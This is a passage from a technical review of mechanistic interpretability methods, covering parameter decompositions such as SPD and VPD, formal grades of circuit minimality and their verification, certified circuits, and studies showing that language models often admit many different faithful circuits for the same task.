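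where $N$ is the number of weights. This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. The minimality loss requires a few components to be enough for each input. APD ranks the components by attribution score, adds up the top $k$ to get a smaller set of weights $\kappa(x)$, and measures how far the output moves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}=D\big(f_{\theta}(x),f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big).$$

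A third loss favours simple components, which involve few layers and few directions within each layer.

APD is expensive because every component is as large as the whole network. Someone also has to guess $k$, and attribution scores can be wrong. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems with a method called SPD. Its subcomponents are pieces of a single weight matrix, each of which reads one direction $v_c$ and writes one direction $u_c$:

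$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Small auxiliary networks predict each subcomponent's importance $g_c(x)$, between 0 and 1, on each input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is uniform between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays intact. One with importance 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. Besides the faithfulness loss, training minimises

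$$D\big(f(x\,|\,W'),f(x\,|\,W)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p,$$

where $W'$ contains the masked weights. The second term pushes every importance towards zero, and the first pushes it back up if weakening the subcomponent changes the output.

Random masks can expose effects that cancel. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to a score. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant in a test that deletes everything at once. With random masks $m_1$ and $m_2$, the score changes by $3(m_1-m_2)$, whose average square is 1.5, so minimizing the loss forces their importance up.

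Interchangeable parts are harder to handle, as when the output is $\min(1,m_1+m_2)$ and either part is enough. Giving one part an importance of 1 and the other 0 keeps the output correct for every mask, at a penalty of 1. Giving each 0.5 also works, at a penalty of $2^{1-p}$. Training therefore favours giving each 0.5 if $p$ is above 1, and keeping only one part if $p$ is below 1. When only one is kept, the losses don't determine which, just as with the two inputs of an OR gate in a circuit search.

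SPD's subcomponents must add up to the original weights, which should discourage feature splitting. If SPD cuts a subcomponent into two halves, the network still needs both halves whenever it needed the whole, so the penalty rises.

### Toy models with known answers

In the simplest test, a small network compresses 5 features into 2 dimensions, or 40 into 10, and reconstructs them. The correct components are the columns of its weight matrix, one per feature. The table compares these columns with the closest components that each method found. For both measures, 1 is a perfect match.

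| Network | APD, cosine similarity | APD, relative length | SPD, cosine similarity | SPD, relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods found the right directions, but APD's components were up to 11% too short. Bushnaq and colleagues then added to the network a layer that copies its input unchanged. A transcoder could split such a layer into ever narrower latents. In the two-dimensional network, SPD used two subcomponents for this layer, the minimum possible, while APD failed to find the right components.

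In a harder test, 50 neurons approximate 100 functions, one for each input. SPD split the neurons' input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, and their output matrix into 50, which the network seems to use together, effectively as a single component. APD had split the output matrix into about 100 components. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a poor choice of $k$, but they also say they didn't know the right answer for this matrix beforehand, so the test only partly compares SPD against a known answer. When the penalty on importance was too strong, SPD also split the output matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function, but with high reconstruction error.

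### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest of these decompositions in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not its embeddings. Their method, VPD, extends SPD with adversarial masks, which it chooses by using gradients to make the output as wrong as possible.

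Random masks can miss the damage caused by removing a particular combination of subcomponents. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each contribute 0.1 to a score, half raising it and half lowering it. Random masks typically change the score by about 0.9, because most of the changes cancel. An adversary can change it by 50 by switching off all the subcomponents that lower it.

VPD also adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important. The penalty for one subcomponent that is important on 200 tokens is $200\log_2 201$, or about 1,530, while the total for two that are important on 100 tokens each is about 1,332. This favors separating unrelated functions that would otherwise share a subcomponent.

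Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 remained in use. On an average token, 205 of these, or about 2%, had an importance above zero. The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts in place. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Parts in place | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
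| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unimportant ones removed | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 subcomponents therefore preserve much of the model's behaviour, but the rest still matter collectively. The decomposition also has limited resistance to an adversary that searches for damaging masks. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance wouldn't be desirable, but they describe the decomposition as "clearly not at all robust" at 160 steps or more.

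One comparison of VPD with transcoders replaced all four MLP layers at once. VPD lost less accuracy for the same number of active parts, whether the parts counted were subcomponents or parameters. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while standard transcoders learn to imitate each layer. When both methods trained on the same objectives, this advantage disappeared, although VPD's performance held up better when it was tested on an objective other than the one used in training.

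The 205 subcomponents cover everything the model does on a token, so their number isn't comparable with the 12 nodes of the quotation-mark circuit, which covers one behaviour. To explain a single behaviour, such as choosing "his" or "her", Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the subcomponents again for that behaviour. They also used their understanding of individual subcomponents to rewrite by hand part of how the model predicts emotions. This edit tests their understanding directly on the network being explained, which Gao and colleagues can do in a dense model only through a bridge.

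## Proving that a circuit is minimal

The circuit that closes a quotation mark has 12 nodes, but nobody has proved that 11 would be too few. A pruning method stops when it finds nothing more to remove, so its result depends on which removals it tries. The minimality test for the name circuit requires only that each head matters in some situation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a scale of stricter standards and gives algorithms that provably meet them, at least on small networks.

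### Six nodes and four grades

Their example network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Node 1 computes $x_2$, nodes 2 and 3 both compute $x_1$, nodes 4 and 5 both compute $x_1\oplus x_2$ ($\oplus$ means XOR), and node 6 is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Equal values cancel under XOR, so nodes 2 and 3 cancel, as do nodes 4 and 5, and the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit is any subset of the nodes, and it is faithful if the XOR of its nodes equals $x_2$ for all four input combinations.

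| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks it | all six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | 1, 2, 3 | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | 2, 4 | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | 1 | 1 |

The circuit made of nodes 1, 2 and 3 is locally minimal because removing any one node changes the output. It is not subset-minimal, because removing nodes 2 and 3 together leaves node 1, which is faithful alone. The circuit made of nodes 2 and 4 computes $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$, and it is subset-minimal because neither node is faithful alone. But it is still twice as large as it needs to be, since node 1 is enough.

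Hadad and colleagues use nodes 1 to 5 as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. By their definition, this circuit is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five nodes breaks it. The circuit of all six nodes is a better example because it still works without node 6.

All 16 faithful circuits in this network are quasi-minimal, so the weakest grade excludes none of them.

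### How many tests each grade takes

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) introduces a binary search that finds a quasi-minimal circuit among $n$ components in about $\log_2 n$ tests. The search lists the components in some order and removes the first half. If the rest is still faithful, it removes more of the list, and otherwise it removes less. It ends at a point where the circuit is faithful without the first $k$ components but breaks if one more is removed.

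A greedy pass like ACDC's tries removing each component once, which takes $n$ tests. The circuit is quasi-minimal at some point during the pass, but a later removal can make a component dispensable after the pass has tested and kept it. Repeating the pass until nothing changes gives a locally minimal circuit and takes at most about $n^2/2$ tests. For the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, the three procedures need about 15, 32,000 and up to 512 million tests, respectively.

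More tests don't always give a smaller circuit. In the six-node network, a greedy pass in any order removes node 6 and keeps the other five, and repeating the pass removes nothing more. Binary search over the list from node 6 to node 1 returns nodes 1, 2 and 3 after two tests. If the list runs from node 1 to node 6, it returns the whole network.

The same can happen with ordinary neurons. Suppose two neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, a third passes on $x$, and the output is the first minus the second plus the third. Removing any one of them changes the output for positive $x$, but removing the first two together does not change it. With 500 such cancelling pairs, a greedy search keeps 1,001 neurons when one is enough.

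### When adding a component can't hurt

A faithfulness test is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. With such a test, a greedy pass needs only $n$ tests to find a subset-minimal circuit, which is the third grade. To see why, suppose the pass kept component $c$ because removing it made the circuit unfaithful, yet some smaller part of the final circuit is faithful without $c$. Adding back every other component that was present when the pass tested $c$ would keep that smaller circuit faithful, which contradicts the failed test.

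The usual tests of faithfulness aren't monotonic, so a circuit that passes can fail when components are added to it. For example, node 1 can be faithful on its own even if nodes 1 and 2 together are not. In GPT-2, the simple 13-head circuit for the name task matched the model's score more closely than the 26-head circuit did.

Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a stricter test is monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass if components are added to it. The test requires the circuit to match the network for every input in a range, and for every value that the ablated components could take on inputs from the same range or a wider one. These values include each component's real value, so adding a component to the circuit only fixes it at a value the test has already covered.

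The proof also assumes that the ablated components can take their values in any combination, which real networks will rarely satisfy. In the example with the cancelling pair, both ReLU neurons always have the same value, so they still cancel when their values come from another input $z$, and the third neuron alone is a faithful circuit. Adding the first neuron to that circuit stops the pair from cancelling and produces an error of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. The test is then no longer monotonic, and the guarantee of subset-minimality doesn't apply.

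### Finding the smallest circuit through blocking sets

Even with a monotonic test, a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. Suppose a behaviour needs component 1, at least one of components 2 and 3, and at least one of components 3 and 4. Components 1 and 3 are enough, but a greedy pass that tests component 3 first will drop it and then have to keep 1, 2 and 4.

A blocking set is a group of components, at least one of which must be in every faithful circuit. Here the smallest blocking sets are {1}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, and the smallest selection with a member from each is {1, 3}. Hadad and colleagues prove that, for a monotonic test, the smallest selection with a member from every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit.

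Their algorithm looks for blocking sets of one component, then two, then three, by removing each group from the full network and testing what is left. After testing each size, a solver finds the smallest selection that includes a member of every blocking set found so far. If this selection is faithful, no smaller circuit is. If it isn't, its size is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In the example, the solver selects {1} after the single components are tested, but this isn't faithful. After the pairs are tested, it selects {1, 3}, which is faithful.

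If a faster method, such as a greedy pass, returns a circuit whose size equals the lower bound, the bound also proves that this circuit is as small as possible. Computing the bound takes longer as the number of groups grows. A network with 34 components has 6,579 groups of up to three components, while one with 32,000 edges has more than 5 trillion groups of up to three edges.

### Checking a whole range of inputs

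The six-node network has only four inputs, so one can test them all. An image has far too many possible variations for that, but a neural network verifier can try to prove that a condition on the network's output holds for every input in a given range. It calculates bounds on the neurons' values layer by layer. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

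To check a circuit $C$ of a network $G$, Hadad and colleagues join the two into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier then tries to prove that

$$|f_G(z)-f_C(z)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ in the range},$$

where $f$ is the score of the right class and $\delta$ is the tolerance. Verifying the two separately would be much weaker. If each score lies between 3 and 7, the separate bounds allow a difference of 4, even if the scores are equal on every input.

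For a range of ablation values, the circuit receives a fixed image and the full network receives a varying one. The full network's activations replace those outside the circuit. A version with three copies of the network covers varying inputs and varying ablation values at once.

### Results on small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tried this on four image networks. The components were neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. For each circuit, they ran a greedy pass on three images, usually of the same class, with zero ablation. In one version they tested faithfulness only on the three images, and in the other they verified it for all small changes to those images' pixels.

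| Network | Components | Size, tested on images | Size, verified | Image-tested circuits that are robust | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

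The ordinary version took less than a second. All the verified circuits are robust by construction, but they have one to three more components on average than the ordinary ones. In the digit network, the verified circuits contained nearly everything in the ordinary ones and added about four neurons.

The comparison puts the ordinary version at a disadvantage because its search included no changed images. A fairer baseline would also have tested random or deliberately damaging changes to the three images, and it might have been much more robust even without a proof.

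Verified circuits also take longer to find and include more neurons as the range grows. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, they took 28 minutes and averaged 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons. None of the ordinary circuits was robust to changes of that size, but a circuit with 85% of the network's neurons explains little about which of them matter.

Results for robustness to ablation values were similar. Of the digit circuits that passed with zero ablation, 58% stayed faithful when the replacement values came from slightly altered images, as did 56% of those found with mean ablation. The verified circuits were smaller here, with 17.0 neurons against 20.0 and 19.2, probably because values from a nearly identical image disrupt the network less than zeros do. In the network for everyday objects, all three kinds of circuit kept about 90% of the filters. The verifier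 timed out on 31% of the final checks, and the reported percentages exclude these.

Hadad and colleagues compared the search algorithms on 50 individual images of digits, requiring both kinds of robustness. Binary search was fastest but found larger circuits than the greedy pass. The blocking-set method, which they stopped at groups of three, was slowest. No circuit was smaller than the lower bound, and some greedy circuits matched it. For those images, no smaller circuit exists if the test was monotonic.

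On one image, the search removed every component and the empty circuit still passed. The replacement values came from almost the same image, so they contained most of the information the network needed for its answer. Hadad and colleagues excluded this case, but the same effect could make other circuits look smaller than they should. Time limits can leave a circuit larger than necessary, because the search keeps any component that the verifier can't prove removable in time.

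### What makes the problem hard

Better software can't eliminate all of this computation. Adolfi and colleagues analysed how much computation circuit discovery requires in multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network that forms the MLP layers of a transformer. One problem they studied is deciding whether any circuit with at most $k$ neurons reproduces the network's output on a particular input. Checking one candidate takes a single run, but each neuron added to the network doubles the number of possible circuits. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network.

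Finding a circuit that works on every possible input is harder still, because even checking one candidate requires searching through the inputs. Finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output is also intractable. Many of these problems stay hard even when the network has few layers or an approximate answer is enough.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify more modest problems that are feasible to solve. The binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit, and running the network once per input is enough to find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and not to another.

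Worst-case hardness means that no efficient method works on every network, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. An efficient method may still work on trained networks. A heuristic may regularly find the smallest circuit without proving that it is the smallest. Modern solvers can handle many large NP-hard problems, which is why the blocking-set method can work. Adolfi and colleagues also show how to convert some circuit problems into forms with better-understood heuristics. But switching to transformers doesn't avoid the worst case, because transformers contain perceptrons.

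### A guarantee for the set of examples

A proof about one circuit doesn't guarantee that the search would return the same circuit from slightly different examples. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that works with any circuit search. The method deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component in the circuit if the runs show, with high confidence, that the component's chance of selection exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and excludes it if its chance of exclusion exceeds $\tau$. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out of the circuit.

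The guarantee covers up to

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of examples. A run is unaffected by $r$ such edits if it happens to delete all the edited examples, which has probability $p^r$. The edits can therefore change a component's chance of selection by at most $1-p^r$. With the default values for images, $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, one edit can lower a chance of 0.95 to 0.55 but no further, while two could lower it to 0.31. The formula accordingly gives $r=1$. Deleting 99% of the examples in each run would give $r=59$, but then the original set has to be large.

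Anani and colleagues claim that the circuit stays exactly the same after these edits. Their formula supports only the weaker claim that most runs still match the original decision. Suppose the search always selects a component unless one example is present. Adding that example lowers the component's chance of selection from 1 to 0.6. This is still a majority, but it is below 0.95, so the method abstains and the component disappears from the circuit.

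In GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the underlying search, the certified circuits used 12.9% of the edges on the name task and 1.0% on greater-than. Circuits from EAP-IG alone used 30.0% and 4.0%. All of these circuits got every answer right. The smaller name circuit still has about 4,000 edges. Anani and colleagues report the best settings for each task. The procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search because the runs can share most of their calculations.

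In an image classifier with 101 layers, certified circuits were smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones, but they clearly didn't reproduce the model's behaviour. They kept 34% of the channels and were right on 95% of images, compared with 70% of the channels and 83% of images for ordinary circuits. The full model was right on only 78%. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get a perfect score on crocodiles. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%.

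A stable selection can also be consistently wrong. When both inputs of an OR gate are on, a plain gradient score misses both, whichever examples remain, so the method would certify that neither is in the circuit.

### How far this is from large language models

Anani and colleagues expect their method to extend to larger language models but have not tested it on any. Proving faithfulness and minimality is much further from being practical for such models. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and each of its 34 tests took about 18 seconds. GPT-2 small has about 12,000 times as many parameters. At the same speed per test, one greedy pass over its edges would take almost a week, and each test would be far harder. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof and verification methods still work only on small models because they are difficult to scale to modern transformers.

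One way around this is to change the model until a solver can handle it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a verified circuit with three edges that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. Attempts to find a verifiable circuit in the model had failed, so the researchers removed the normalisation steps after training and replaced some attention heads with small programs. The proof covers 1,280 specified prompts and applies to the rebuilt model, not the original trained model.

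## Different small circuits for the same task

A proof that no smaller circuit exists doesn't rule out a different circuit of the same size. An OR gate, for example, allows two, because either input is enough to turn it on. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the standard criteria for a good explanation are ever met by only one explanation. They borrow the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely.

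Researchers trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, using networks small enough that they could enumerate every candidate explanation. An explanation must specify an algorithm and the part of the network that carries it out. Researchers can start with the algorithm and look for matching neurons, or start with a circuit and interpret it.

One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another checks whether the first input is on without the second, or the second without the first. The two always give the same output and differ only in their intermediate steps. To test whether an algorithm matches a network, one replaces an intermediate value in the algorithm, and the activations of the matching neurons, with those from a run on another input, then compares the outputs. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, two different algorithms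 for XOR passed this test perfectly, and each matched several groups of neurons. A search that started from circuits instead found many parts of the network that computed XOR without error, and each allowed several consistent ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons.

Méloux and colleagues count these explanations as incompatible because they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but differ in the steps or their location. They say researchers could either accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the network, or adopt stricter criteria. However, an XOR circuit only has to handle four possible inputs, while a language model's circuit has to work on many different sentences, which might leave fewer alternatives.

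### Two circuits that share 96 edges

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* tests this on GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues use DiscoGP, which learns a mask over edges and replaces the pruned ones with zeros. After finding one circuit with edges $R$, they search again with an extra penalty on reusing those edges:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges and $\sigma(l_e)$ is, as before, the probability of keeping edge $e$. The penalty discourages overlap but doesn't forbid it, so the search can still reuse an edge when necessary.

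On the indirect-object task, this produced one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 in their union. When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%. On eight other tasks, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits shared between 5.1% and 11.0% of their edges, and the circuits' accuracies ranged from 91.3% to 100%.

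Even with the penalty, the two circuits shared about twice as many edges as chance would give, though Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to chance. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 of the graph's roughly 32,500 edges, or 1.9% of their union. Without the penalty, two runs with different random seeds shared 292 edges, or 18.5%, when chance would give about 27. The search therefore clearly tends to select certain edges, though it can avoid most of them when overlap is penalized.

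The circuits also differ less in their components than in the connections between them. They share 64.2% of the attention heads, MLP layers and other nodes in their union. But each circuit includes about 70% of all nodes, so choosing nodes at random would give an overlap of about 54%.

### Twenty circuits and a chain of three edges

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times. With the penalty, the circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 edges were in all 20 circuits. Without the penalty, the circuits used 6,560 different edges, and 20 edges were in every circuit. Repeating the experiment on Pythia-160M gave a similar pattern, although its circuits were larger and only about 80% accurate.

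Counting the edges that appear in every circuit is a strict test for a common core. An edge that each search has a 90% chance of finding has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 circuits. If the circuits were random sets of this size, almost certainly no edge would appear in all of them, so 11 is a lot. Those 11 edges also reached over 90% accuracy on their own. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that repeated searches don't converge on a common core.

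By testing combinations of the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found a circuit of only three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%. The edges form a chain:

1. from the input to the first MLP layer,
2. from that MLP layer to the value of attention head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0),
3. from that head to the output.

The head in this chain is one of the negative name movers from the hand-made circuit, which normally attend to "Mary" and lower its score. In the three-edge circuit, no information reaches the head's query or key, so it attends equally to every token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. If the head still lowers the score of every name it attends to, the score for "John" falls about twice as much as the score for "Mary", and the circuit picks "Mary".

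This would explain how three edges can solve the task so well, but the computation would differ from the one the head performs in the intact model. Adding a second "Mary" to the prompts would test the explanation. The two names would then occur equally often, so the circuit should lose most of its accuracy if the explanation is right.

Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable to the full model, because removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. The three-edge circuit by itself does need all three, since removing any one disconnects the input from the output. Removing any two of the three from the full model lowered accuracy to about 31%. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model tends to choose the wrong name.

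When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three edges during the search, DiscoGP could no longer find a circuit that did the whole task with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded only when they split the task by the order of the names. In one half, the right answer is always the first name ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"), and in the other it is always the second. A circuit for either half could pick a name by its position without detecting which name is repeated, so the successful searches don't show that the model can solve the original task without the chain.

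### Does the full network use both circuits?

The mask doesn't change any weights, so every edge in these circuits exists in GPT-2. But Drori's nonsense pronoun task showed that pruning can produce a computation that the intact network never performs, and replacing the pruned edges with zeros makes this more likely.

Chen and colleagues claim that the different circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. Their removal test casts doubt on whether the two large circuits are independent. Removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, so if each circuit did the whole task on its own, the model should still choose the right name. Instead, accuracy fell to 46%. Either the 96 shared edges include something that both circuits need, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit once the first is removed.

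The three-edge chain makes the first possibility plausible. Since DiscoGP couldn't find an accurate circuit without the chain, both large circuits probably contain at least part of it. Removing two of the chain's edges makes the full model fail, so a circuit that contains those two can pass the removal test whatever its other thousand edges do.

Other search methods provide the best evidence that the result isn't specific to DiscoGP or zero ablation. Chen and colleagues varied the order in which ACDC tests the attention heads within a layer, an order that doesn't affect the model's computation. They also ran Edge Pruning with different random seeds.

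| Search on the name task | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 | 99.6% |
| ACDC, values from corrupted prompts | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
| Edge Pruning, loss on the right name | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |
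| Edge Pruning, loss on all next-token probabilities | 499 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |

These numbers depend on how many runs one compares, so they are most useful for comparisons within each method. Edge Pruning found quite different circuits without using zeros, so zero ablation can't be the only cause of the variation. But the choice of ablation made a large difference for ACDC. The edges common to every circuit made up about half of an average circuit when ACDC used values from corrupted prompts, compared with a seventh when it used zeros.

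The two Edge Pruning rows show how the target affects the overlap between circuits. When the loss covered only the right answer, 35 edges were in every circuit. When a circuit had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, 226 were. Chen and colleagues think the broader loss forces the search to keep edges that have nothing to do with the task. That is probably true of some of the extra edges. But accuracy on this task is also a very lenient target, because it depends only on which of two names scores higher. A circuit that favoured "Mary" by 0.01 on every prompt would be 100% accurate, while the full model's average margin is above 3. This leniency therefore explains part of the variety among the circuits.

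### Counting possible circuits

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose that keeping edge $e$ adds a fixed vector $s_e$ to the model's output scores over a set of test prompts. A circuit's effect is then the sum of the vectors of its edges. Two circuits $A$ and $B$ behave almost identically on the test if

$$\sum_{e\in A}s_e\approx\sum_{e\in B}s_e.$$

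The proof divides the range of possible sums into small bins. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits must fall into the same bin and have nearly the same effect. With enough circuits per bin, some pair in a bin must also share few edges. If the model scores its answer far enough above the alternatives, the small difference between the two circuits can't change the answer.

Whether there are more circuits than bins depends on the number of test prompts. A graph of 32,500 edges contains about $10^{1937}$ different circuits of 1,000 edges. If the output on each prompt is a single number sorted into 100 bins, two prompts give 10,000 combinations of bins, so an enormous number of circuits must match. With 1,000 prompts there are $10^{2000}$ combinations, more than the number of circuits, so counting alone no longer proves that any circuits match. Matching circuits may still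 exist, since real edge vectors are far from random.

The argument has two other weak points. First, it treats the effects of edges as additive near the full model, but these circuits remove about 96% of the edges, which is a drastic change to a nonlinear network. Second, two circuits in the same bin match each other but may not match the full model, so the theorem has to assume that both circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's. The theorem therefore explains why there could be many faithful circuits, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2 has two faithful circuits with little in common.

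### Different edges, same mechanism

Two equally faithful circuits that share few edges may still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In their main task, a sequence such as A B C D appears in the prompt, A B C appears again later, and the model has to continue with D. Four conditions used tokens from different bands of training-data frequency, and a fifth, the control, used tokens sampled according to frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

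Circuits from different bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. Even so, the models do not seem to copy rare words by a special mechanism. If they did, the edges found only with rare tokens should help mainly on rare tokens, but these edges improved accuracy on all the bands. Edges that appeared in the circuits for most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between prompts from different bands also showed that the models could use them interchangeably.

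Repeated runs on the same band also gave different edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore suspect that a search finds one of many interchangeable circuits, and that small differences in the input affect which one it finds. A shorter study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

A null result like this could also mean that the tests are too weak to detect a real difference. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a token from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules, and the tests that gave the null result detected the difference in these models. The tests could still miss an advantage of less than about 1 to 3 percentage points on a circuit's own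 band. They also compare whole components, so they can't detect specialisation among the features inside a component.

This result shows that a small overlap in edges is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. It doesn't show that the GPT-2 circuits of Chen and colleagues share a mechanism, because the models, tasks and search methods differ. The two studies also define a common core differently. The core of Bayat Makou and colleagues can include an edge that appears in most runs, while Chen and colleagues report an intersection, which excludes any edge missing from even one of 20 runs.

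### When the prompts change

Changing the prompts without changing the task can also change the circuit. Chen and colleagues ran EAP on the name task with different sets of names, which shouldn't matter to the mechanism. The circuits differed, and overlapped less as the number of selected edges grew. Anani and colleagues cite a second study by Méloux's team, in which circuits from EAP-IG changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. Some of this variation may be systematic. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work in which researchers traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the name task and found that the circuits formed families, which suggests the model processes different sentence templates somewhat differently.

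Anani and colleagues' certification method keeps only the components that a search selects consistently. In image classifiers, they also repeated the search on new kinds of images of the same objects. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than ordinary circuits did, although both varied a lot on one image set. Consistent selection makes a circuit reproducible, but it doesn't rule out another circuit that the search is less likely to find.

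The clearest evidence on the other side is *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026), which studies animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. It used pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", which should be followed by a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which should be followed by a thing or event. The study applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. To reach 85% faithfulness, Qwen 3 needed 1.74% of its edges, while the others needed between 7% and 13%.

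Searches on three different samples of these sentences found circuits that overlapped by 80% to 100%. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while removing other groups of 20 lowered it much less. Punzo and colleagues then deleted either the top 20 edges or the whole circuit and searched again in what was left. They found no strong backup circuit in any model.

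Deleting the first circuit is a stricter test than penalising overlap, because the second search can't reuse any of its edges. One of the most important connections in these models runs from the input to the first MLP layer, and much of the later processing probably depends on it. The second search would miss a circuit that needed this connection but differed everywhere else. DiscoGP likewise found many circuits for the name task when it could reuse edges, but no accurate one when it had to avoid the three-edge chain. Both studies are therefore compatible with a few edges being hard to replace and many others being easy to replace.

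The overlap between samples is high partly because all the sentences followed one template. When Punzo and colleagues removed the final "the" so that a name could follow, and searched again, the new circuits shared only about 40% to 70% of their edges with the originals. They describe their circuits as specific to the task and not unique.

### All 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons

Researchers can test every subset of a small enough group of neurons instead of relying on a search. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for groups of 12, which have $2^{12}=4{,}096$ subsets. This small, single-author preprint follows up an example from the interpretability company Goodfire, in which Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but switched to "Simba" after researchers removed a group of 18 neurons. That result shows that the group matters,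 but not whether removing only four of those neurons, or a different group, would have caused the same switch.

Yavuz tested three smaller models on two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz then measured the margin between the answers, which is the score of the final answer minus that of the intermediate one. A subset of these neurons flips the answer if replacing their activations makes the margin negative.
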